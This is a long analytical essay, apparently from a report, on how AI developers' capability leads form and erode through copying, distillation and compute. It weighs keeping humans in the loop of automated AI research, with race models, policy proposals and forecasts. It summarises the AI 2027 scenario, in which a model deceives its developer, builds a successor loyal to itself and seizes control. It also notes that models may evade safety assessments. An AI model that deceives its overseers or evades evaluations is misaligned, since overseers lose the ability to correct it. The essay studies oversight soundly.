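No model currently stays on top for long. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its capabilities index, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the top place, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the jumps between leaders have also become smaller, and some are within the margin of error.

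Companies stay on top longer than models do, and a company that keeps replacing its own best model can lead for much longer than seven weeks. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. Based on Epoch AI's dates and scores, OpenAI held the top place for all but about three weeks of the 13 months to October 2025.

Open models, which anyone can download, give another measure of how fast capabilities spread. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months on this lenient test, and six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds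 the frontier has gained since September 2024.

Other comparisons give a similar range. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses the first test results to calculate a preliminary index score for Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the strongest open model it had tested with earlier closed ones, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later comparison.

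| Who trails whom | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open models behind closed ones in cybersecurity, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open models behind closed ones in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Kimi K3 behind American models, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

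The estimated lead depends heavily on the test used. On a different index, which gives more weight to everyday agent and coding tasks, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. If the trends continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on that index, but never on Epoch AI's.

All of these figures come from models that outsiders could test. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. That is nearly as long as the median model stays at the top, so a ranking of internal models could look quite different. The developers also had similar levels of automation, since all of them kept people in their research. The lags therefore measure how quickly rivals follow a leader that works at an ordinary pace and sells access to its models, whereas a fully automated developer might work faster and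 not sell access.

### How rivals copy

Developers learn a lot from what their rivals publish, and they learn something even from announcements alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built their own reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Catching up can also take longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test of machine-learning tasks.

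Even if a developer stops publishing, its rivals know what is possible and roughly what to aim for once customers use its model. If the developer keeps the model internal, its rivals may not know that there is anything to copy. Hyperdimensional expects AI research to be automated almost entirely out of public view. A secretive developer can also keep reading everything its rivals publish, so ideas would mostly pass from them to it.

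Unpublished knowledge spreads when researchers change employers. Some leave the largest companies for smaller ones, as some have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, but researchers also move the other way. The leading companies have an advantage in pay. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

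Full automation would reduce how much knowledge spreads through employees who join competitors, because AI agents would do the research and the few people left might not understand the newest methods well enough to explain them. A supervised developer would still employ many people who understood its research and could take that knowledge to a competitor.

Companies can also train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which is usually called distillation. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the best scored 72.6% on a school mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. The smallest scored only 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for distillation. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini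 more than 100,000 times to find out why it works so well.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, and less still for narrow skills. The follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well on many kinds of problem. A leader can also block distillation more easily than any other way of catching up, since nobody can collect answers from a model they can't use.

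Keeping a model internal doesn't prevent theft. The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are still on the developer's servers, and a thief who copies them can use the model without training it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research systems to run on networks cut off from the outside, partly to keep weights and research results from getting out.

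A stolen model soon goes out of date. If the victim works at ten times the normal pace, two months after the theft it has made another 20 months of ordinary progress. To keep up, the thief would need enough chips to do its own research with the stolen model at the same speed. It would also have to remove its human supervisors, as the victim did, because waiting for their approval would slow it down.

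Secrecy doesn't prevent another developer from finding the same improvement independently. This might happen often between developers that use similar agents, since the undirected agents in the weak-to-strong study soon converged on the same few approaches. But a supervised developer can rediscover improvements only as fast as it does its own research. If its automated rival makes discoveries ten times as fast, the supervised developer takes ten times as long to rediscover them all, and the gap keeps growing.

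### A race with a copying lag

Suppose that the supervised developer can reproduce any advance *k* months after its rival makes it. Its model is then never worse than the one its rival had *k* months ago:

largest gap in capability = the rival's progress over the last *k* months

The gap in time can't exceed *k*, but the gap in capability depends on how much the rival gets done in that time. With *k* at four months:

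| | Rival at normal pace | Rival at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in time | 4 months | 4 months |
| Lead, in months of progress at the normal pace | 4 | 40 |
| Lead in index points, at 14 a year | 5 | 47 |
| Lead in software efficiency, if it doubles every 4.5 months | 1.9-fold | 470-fold |

GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro were released about three years apart and differ by 33 points on Epoch AI's index. A 47-point lead would be larger than that, even if the supervised developer copied everything after four months. Nobody knows whether the index would keep rising in a straight line if progress were that fast, but the example shows why quick copying in the past doesn't guarantee a close race.

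If the automated developer is four months ahead when its research becomes ten times as fast, its lead grows to 13 months within one month and 31 months within three. The lead levels off at 40 months after the fourth month, when the supervised developer starts to copy discoveries its rival made at the new pace.

The usual way of measuring a gap would not show this growth. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Three months into the example, the backward-looking gap is still four months, as it was before the acceleration, but without copying, the supervised developer would need 31 months to reach its rival's current level. Most of the published lags are backward-looking. By scaling01's forward-looking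 measure, Chinese models needed about 11 months from Mythos Preview's announcement to match its estimated score, roughly twice Kimi K3's backward-looking gap.

Copying also helps an automated developer that starts far behind. If it works 1.28 times as fast as its rival, it needs 43 months to close a 12-month lead. If it can first copy everything its rival did more than four months ago, it needs only 14 months to close the remaining four-month lead. Copying therefore makes the automated developer more likely to overtake its rival and limits the lead that follows.

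A leading developer that stops work loses its lead faster when rivals can copy its advances. Without copying, an automated developer with a 40-month lead could stop for three years and still be ahead of a rival working at the normal pace. If the rival could copy each advance after four months, the developer would lose the whole lead four months after stopping.

All this assumes that *k* stays the same, which it may not. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would have to train its own model, which might take three months. Better AI could shorten the rest of the work by helping the follower reconstruct methods from the clues it has. But a follower may also be limited in how much it can absorb. If the rival makes ten months' worth of progress each month and the supervised developer can check and adopt only three, the supervised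 developer falls behind by another seven months' worth of progress every month.

### Chips and revenue

A company that copies a method still needs the chips to use it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies make up for this by finding new methods faster. Many of the best-known methods, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips.

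A lead in compute can be expressed as a lead in time. Hyperdimensional quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that each leading company makes its training and other methods about four times as efficient every year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in compute equals about 20 months of improvement in methods. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, the follower still has a 2.5-fold disadvantage, or about eight months. This is close to the average lag of Chinese models, though the match is partly luck, because Epoch AI gives no exact figure for the saving from distillation.

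An automated developer with few chips could in principle overcome this disadvantage. If its methods improved ten times as fast as those of a supervised rival with ten times the compute, it would make up the 20 months in just over two. But the rival could run ten times as many experiments and ten times as many AI researchers, so the smaller developer would probably find it very hard to improve that fast. Epoch AI expects the use of AI researchers to become important in the next few years and to widen the gap between companies with many chips and those with few, even if the ratio of their chips stays the same.

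The leading developers pay for much of their compute with revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, and that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought in that revenue. Epoch AI has found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so a company can't rely on one good model for long. It has to keep improving or offer something else that customers want.

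An automated developer that keeps its best model internal blocks distillation, but it may lose customers to a supervised rival that sells its best model and spends the money on chips. Suppose the rival's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, which is OpenAI's recent rate, while lost sales hold the automated developer's growth to 1.6-fold. If they start with equal compute, the rival has 1.5 times as much as the automated developer after about 15 months. If extra chips shorten experiments in exact proportion, that is enough to cancel a 1.28-fold advantage in speed. An automated developer with a much larger speed advantage could keep its best model internal for longer, and investors might pay for its chips in the meantime.

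American companies seem likely to keep their advantage in compute over Chinese companies for some time. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because China will struggle to produce more chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap in AI may be widening. Epoch AI is much less certain about the longer run, since Chinese companies can rent or smuggle chips and China may learn to make better ones. So if a Chinese developer automated first, it would probably have to win with far fewer chips, and an American developer could keep more human supervision before losing its lead.

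### Spending a lead on supervision

A leader can use its advantage to be more careful. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, explores this choice in two endings. AI systems do almost all the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and speed up its progress on algorithms 50-fold. A Chinese rival has stolen one of its earlier models and is only a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their best model is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to continue.

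In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model after some quick fixes. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it, people trust the successor with more and more power, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. OpenBrain stays ahead of its human competitors, but its leaders lose control of the AI systems.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain isolates the model, confirms that it has been deceiving the company, and shuts it down. OpenBrain then goes back to weaker systems, brings in outside researchers, and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. This takes valuable time, and OpenBrain stays ahead mainly because the American government gives it the computing power of its domestic rivals, raising its share of the world's AI compute from about 20% to 50%.

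By the square-root rule used earlier, 2.5 times the compute lets a developer learn about 1.6 times as much from each cycle. It could then complete 37% fewer cycles and still progress as fast as before. In the four-week example, the extra compute would more than offset the 16% of cycles lost by having someone on call to approve each one, but not the 70% lost by limiting approvals to office hours.

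Without extra chips to offset the delays from human supervision, the leader loses ground. A three-month lead over an automated rival that is otherwise equally fast lasts about 15 months with someone on call, but only five or six weeks if every cycle waits for office hours. These figures ignore any improvement in quality that supervision brings. They also assume that the rival never has to stop, although in the story the rival's AI is untrustworthy too.

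The scenario's speed is one of its more doubtful assumptions. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed guessed that a vast increase in AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, well below the scenario's 50. At 50 times the normal pace, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress, so a rival that copied everything two months later would still be far behind. At twice the normal pace, the same lead equals only four months of ordinary progress.

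The slowdown ending also needs safety research to succeed within months, which AI 2027 acknowledges is optimistic. If the research took two years, even a leader with half the world's compute might have to choose between finishing it and staying ahead. The government would have to move the chips quickly too, despite objections from the companies that owned them.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the lead would be worth less than the scenario assumes. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, when others with good AI of their own could use it to protect their computers and detect new diseases. His objection is convincing if capabilities spread about as quickly as they do now. It is weaker if the leader keeps its best systems internal and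 moves many times faster, because its rivals would then be defending themselves with models that were effectively years out of date.

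## Why developers keep people in the loop or remove them

The fifth premise in the case for automation is that nothing makes the automated developer stop. This premise also assumes that some developer will remove its human supervisors. A developer that fears an accident may keep supervisors even though they slow it down, or it may remove them because it fears losing to a rival more.

### A race in which safety costs speed

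*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race among teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

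A successful project is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success seems as bad to them as a disaster. Skill matters more as μ rises, because the largest possible gap in capability is μ times the advantage a team gets by dropping all its precautions.

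Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the winner gets *s* on average and a loser gets *s*(1 − *e*). But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own precautions, when the gain equals the loss:

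*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If all the teams know everyone's capability, the most capable one wins with *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With *e* at 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams, and what they know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
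| Two teams, nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two teams, their own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Two teams, everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| Five teams, nothing | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Five teams, their own capability | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| Five teams, everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safer when skill matters more, because cutting precautions then accounts for a smaller share of a team's advantage. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. Lower enmity also makes the race safer, and halving it cuts the 42% in the table to 23%.

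Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about their capabilities, since nobody finds out that a rival is close behind. Publishing how fast each developer's research is going could therefore make a race more dangerous. But they add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust teams need to agree on limits. Their result also concerns only information about capability, so telling rivals what precautions a developer takes could have a different effect.

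### When supervision survives the race

Suppose two developers are competing, and human supervision is their only precaution. Either could gain three months of progress by removing all of it. The leader is one month ahead, and both developers know it.

To win, the runner-up has to cut its supervision far enough below the leader's to make up for that month. Its chance of success is then *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can keep that much supervision without tempting the runner-up to overtake. One month is a third of the time gained by removing supervision, so Δ is 0.33. The leader keeps 33% of its supervision if enmity (*e*) is 1, and 67% if it is 0.5.

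Full supervision survives if:

lead ≥ *e* × progress gained by removing supervision

That requires a three-month lead at full enmity and a six-week lead at half. If the saved time compounds and removing people is worth a year of progress, the leader needs a 12-month lead at full enmity and a six-month lead at half. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts American developers at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and American developers' leads over one another are shorter. Leads of that size are enough to keep people in the loop only while removing them gains a developer fairly little.

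In the model, disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions. If the chance were only 10%, the runner-up would be willing to drop all its supervision to win, so the leader could keep only as much supervision as its lead allows. With a one-month lead, it would keep 33% of full supervision even at half enmity, instead of 67%. The risk of disaster would fall to about 7%, but developers who think automation is fairly safe would end up with less supervision than developers who fear it.

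Two other assumptions may lead the model to overstate the danger of the race. The first is that precautions only slow a team down. A supervisor who catches enough errors can speed up useful research, and a developer would keep that supervisor however fierce the competition. The second is that the race has one winner and no second round. When rivals can copy an advance within months, a team loses less by falling behind, which has much the same effect as lower enmity.

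One of Anthropic's policies fits the model well. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised scaling policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. However, Anthropic later decided to delay training its next AI system while rivals were close behind, which is more cautious than the model would predict.

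### Pressures to remove people

Chan and colleagues expect automating AI research to give a company a major competitive edge. Toner and colleagues predict that competition will push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

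A developer that pauses may see its rivals continue. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. *AI #197*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in early December.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls this the largest stock-market listing in history. Shareholders who paid for fast growth may object to supervision that delays it. Still, the pressure didn't stop Amodei from announcing the training delay 11 days after the listing.

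Fear of a rival state gives developers a reason to continue even if they would prefer to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Chan and colleagues warn that a country close to a decisive military advantage might provoke its rivals into threatening or taking preemptive action.

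Outsiders also can't easily see how a company uses AI internally, so it gets little credit for keeping people in its research and could remove them without much immediate criticism. Toner and colleagues add that companies may release information selectively, for example to attract investment. A developer could exaggerate its automation to investors or play it down to regulators.

### What developers say they are aiming for

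According to Hyperdimensional, every frontier developer's public roadmap includes AI agents that build their own successors. OpenAI has the most explicit target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. None of this commits a company to full automation, since people could still choose what an automated researcher works on and whether to use its results.

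Amodei distinguishes between AI that helps with research and AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling fully automated development "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes Altman and Brockman as warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control".

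Some researchers openly defend working on self-improving AI. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence to work on it, gives three reasons:

1. Superintelligent AI could cure diseases and end poverty, and he expects these benefits to outweigh the risks.
2. He thinks people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who do.
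3. Self-improving systems can make AI safer, for example by searching automatically for a model's surprising capabilities and failures and then correcting them.

Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* makes a better case for doing the research than for removing people from it. If supervision delays a cure by six months, many patients are harmed by the wait, but a serious accident could delay the cure for much longer. The automatic search for failures works just as well when a person reviews its findings.

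The claim of inevitability is the weakest of the three. Self-improving AI becomes more likely as more people act on the belief that it is inevitable, and the claim leaves open when it will arrive and how closely people will supervise it. Clune also seems to think policy can affect the outcome. He, Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki are among Chan's co-authors, who urge governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion. So some of the people trying to automate AI research also want there to be a way to slow it down. Clark told CNN that the AI industry is like a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported.

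### Pressures to keep people

Customers who use AI for important work want assurance that it is reliable, and knowing that a named person approved a model may reassure them. Amodei claims that good practices spread because other companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He says customers sometimes have the same effect.

Developers may also have to pay for the harm they cause. Amodei wants them to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law. In court, a developer could probably defend a release more easily if qualified people had reviewed it. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns. If removing supervisors added a 0.1%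 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year, but a company worth $200 billion would expect to lose at most $200 million a year.

Insurers could require human approval as a condition of cover. They would need records of how often automated research goes wrong to price that cover accurately, but those records don't exist because no frontier developer is known to run a fully automated pipeline. Insurers also cap what they pay, so they have little reason to worry about the largest disasters.

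Customers, courts and insurers mostly care about the finished product, so a developer could satisfy them by having people test each model before release, even if AI systems ran the research that produced it. Employees are better placed to protect human supervision of the research because they can see it. According to Ya Libnan, many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. But automation weakens employees' influence too, because a company loses much less when researchers resign if AI systems do the research.

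The last restraint is the developer's own fear of losing control. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with stopping.

### Whether any rule requires a person

A rule can require a person to make research decisions, or it can require a developer only to report what it does. By early December 2026, the main rules and pledges were of the reporting kind or weaker:

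| Rule or pledge | Force | What it provides | Does it require people in research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised scaling policy | Company policy | Safety roadmaps and risk reports | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledge | Outside experts working inside the company | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Company experiment | A delay before a new model helps to improve later ones | No |
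| *Pacing the Frontier* | Request to the American government | Support for tools to slow automated research | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act | Law | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | No |
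| US-China dialogue | Talks | A channel for reporting incidents | No |

Embedded evaluators come closest to having a person present during the research. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that, under Amodei's plan, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of this. thezvi writes that neither company gives them the full employee-like access originally promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, evaluators who only observe don't make the research human-supervised, because it would continue without them.

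Six technology chiefs signed the White House accord on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company could comply with all three provisions while AI systems ran its research.

California's law goes further into the research itself by requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They also have to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. But Toner and colleagues find that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice does much to reveal how automated AI research has become. A developer could report truthfully that nobody supervises its experiments and still comply.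 The RAISE Act, which also relies on safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in use, such as those that screen job applicants, but it doesn't require a person to supervise the research behind a new model. Toner and colleagues add that the act may not apply to internal use outside the EU.

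The United States and China agreed in September to set up the incident channel and continue talking (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit how either country's developers do research.

### Proposals for a speed limit

Amodei now wants Congress to go further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of his essay, lists five principles: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and control over the pace of development. They would apply only to frontier companies.

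The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend it. Under the other principles, regulators could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and models above certain capability thresholds would need matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

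Amodei's stated aim is to keep people involved, but a waiting period doesn't require anyone to decide anything, and once it ends, a model could run research unattended. An agency that can block training is more like the person in the weekend example who can only halt the work. To guarantee a supervised pipeline, lawmakers would have to specify which decisions need a person's approval.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to impose, though he says Anthropic's could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks, while waiting 60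 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even that may be too little for anyone who thinks safety research needs years, but it would give people much more time to study each model.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Exempting smaller companies answers much of this objection, though a small company that reached the frontier would still face those costs. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could shut it off. Chan and colleagues take seriously the similar risk that a government might use badly designed powers to slow every company except its favourite.

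By early December, Congress had passed none of this. Ya Libnan notes that 11 weeks after Amodei's first call to slow down, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September. A company risks little by agreeing publicly as long as it can wait for the others to act.

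### Why a shared limit needs verification

In the race between two teams that don't know their capabilities, with both μ and *e* at 1, each team keeps half its precautions if there is no agreement and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both agree to total safety, each wins half the time and its expected payoff doubles to 0.5.

But if one team secretly cuts its precautions to 82%, it wins two thirds of the time. Its payoff rises to 0.54, and the honest team's falls to 0.33. The honest team then has a reason to cut its own precautions, and both payoffs can fall back to 0.25. Both teams benefit from the agreement, but each must be able to check that the other is keeping it.

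*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) was an early proposal for limits of this kind. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Companies might need a limited exemption from competition law to coordinate, and every developer would have to run the tests honestly. NDTV Profit reports that powerful models may be able to evade assessments, so even an honest developer could miss a dangerous capability.

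A limit on automation is harder to check than a limit on the number of chips in a building, because a data centre uses power in much the same way whether a person or an AI system chose the experiment. An inspector would have to examine records of who approved each experiment. But a developer could have an employee click "approve" on hundreds of experiments without reading them. The comprehension audits described earlier could help expose this.

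Toner and colleagues suggest measures that would be harder to fake together, such as:

- how a developer divides its computing power between experiments designed by people and by AI
- how often people review or intervene in different tasks
- how far the company's best internal model is ahead of its public one

A waiting period is simpler to check, because inspectors can look for whether a given model was used in research before a set date. But the exemption for safety work is a loophole. For example, better ways of training a strong model from weak labels could count as safety research and also make the next model more capable.

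OpenAI has proposed measuring progress directly, using the perplexity of its base models, which is how poorly they predict the next piece of text. A sudden drop in perplexity could reveal unusually fast progress without anyone inspecting the research. But perplexity would miss improvements in later training or in the software around a model, and a secretive developer could leave out its best model.

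Inspectors also have to work quickly enough. A developer that secretly removes its supervisors gains *m* − 1 months on its rivals every month. To keep its total gain below one month, inspectors have to catch it within 1/(*m* − 1) months:

| Relative speed without supervisors | Time inspectors have |
|---|---|
| 1.08 | About a year |
| 1.28 | 3.6 months |
| 2 | 1 month |
| 10 | 3 days |

Yearly audits would be almost frequent enough if automation brought only an 8% advantage. If it made research ten times as fast, inspectors would need continuous access to the research logs. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, which would let authorities act as soon as they found a violation.

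### What a developer outside the limit would gain

A developer in a country that rejects the limit can exceed it openly. According to an analysis of Anthropic's proposals published by Fudan University, a meaningful slowdown requires well-resourced developers in different countries to act under the same conditions, so both the United States and China would have to take part. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants any agreement with an authoritarian government to address the risk of secret violations. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence services to learn about automated research in foreign companies.

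Take the earlier example of a new model every 90 days, and let developers inside the agreement use the previous model while they wait. The outsider's research would then be faster by these factors:

| Waiting period | Each model makes research 20% faster | Each model doubles research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 60 days | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| 90 days | 1.2 | 2 |

An outsider that started seven months behind, the average lag of Chinese models, would need almost three years to catch up at 1.2 times its rivals' pace. At twice their pace, it would need only seven months. Developers that observe a waiting period therefore lose their lead fastest once each model transforms research, which is also when people most need the time.

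Developers inside the agreement could make up for some of this with more chips. Under the square-root rule used earlier, they would need 1.44 times the outsider's experiment compute to offset an advantage of 1.2, and four times as much to offset an advantage of 2. The leading American companies have more than four times the compute of some Chinese rivals, which helps explain why Amodei wants both a domestic speed limit and tighter export controls on chips. But an American developer outside the agreement could have just as many chips as those inside it, so a domestic limit would have to bind all of the largest companies.

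## Forecasts of when full automation arrives and how much it speeds progress

What a developer gains by staying outside a limit depends on whether AI systems can run its research, and on how much faster they would be than people using the same systems. Forecasters differ by about two decades on dates and by more than a factor of ten on speed. For an automated developer to get well ahead of a supervised one, the answer to all four of these questions has to be yes:

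1. Will a frontier developer run a fully automated pipeline by the end of 2028?
2. If so, will it be faster than the best supervised developer, after losses from errors and pauses?
3. If it is faster, could it build a six-month lead even though rivals copy its advances?
4. If it could, will its managers and its government let it run for long enough?

Suppose the chances of a yes are 60%, 70%, 50% and 50%. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates. Multiplied together, they give a 10.5% chance of a six-month lead:

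| Outcome | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody runs a fully automated pipeline by then | 40% |
| Somebody does, but it is no faster | 18% |
| It is faster, but copying keeps its lead below six months | 21% |
| It could build the lead, but somebody stops it | 10.5% |
| It gets six months ahead | 10.5% |

In the most likely outcome here, supervised developers have no automated rival, so a low chance of a large lead does not mean they would win a race against one.

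Adding ten percentage points to any one answer raises the result to between 12% and 12.6%, so no single question seems to matter much more than the others. But the last three all depend on the relative speed *m*. If rivals copy every advance after *k* months, the lead can't exceed *m* × *k*. And if the automated developer starts three months behind, it has to gain nine months in total, which takes 9/(*m* − 1) months without copying or compounding. The table keeps the 60% chance that an automated pipeline appears:

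| Relative speed *m* | Shortest copying lag that allows a six-month lead | Running time needed | Illustrative answers to questions 3 and 4 | Chance of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.6 months | 30 months | 20% and 30% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 3 months | 9 months | 50% and 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 18 days | 1 month | 90% and 80% | 43% |

The lead is twelve times as likely with the fastest of these developers as with the slowest, while raising the chance of an automated pipeline from 30% to 90% would only triple the likelihood of the lead. Even so, most published forecasts are about when full automation will arrive.

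### Three events that forecasts often confuse

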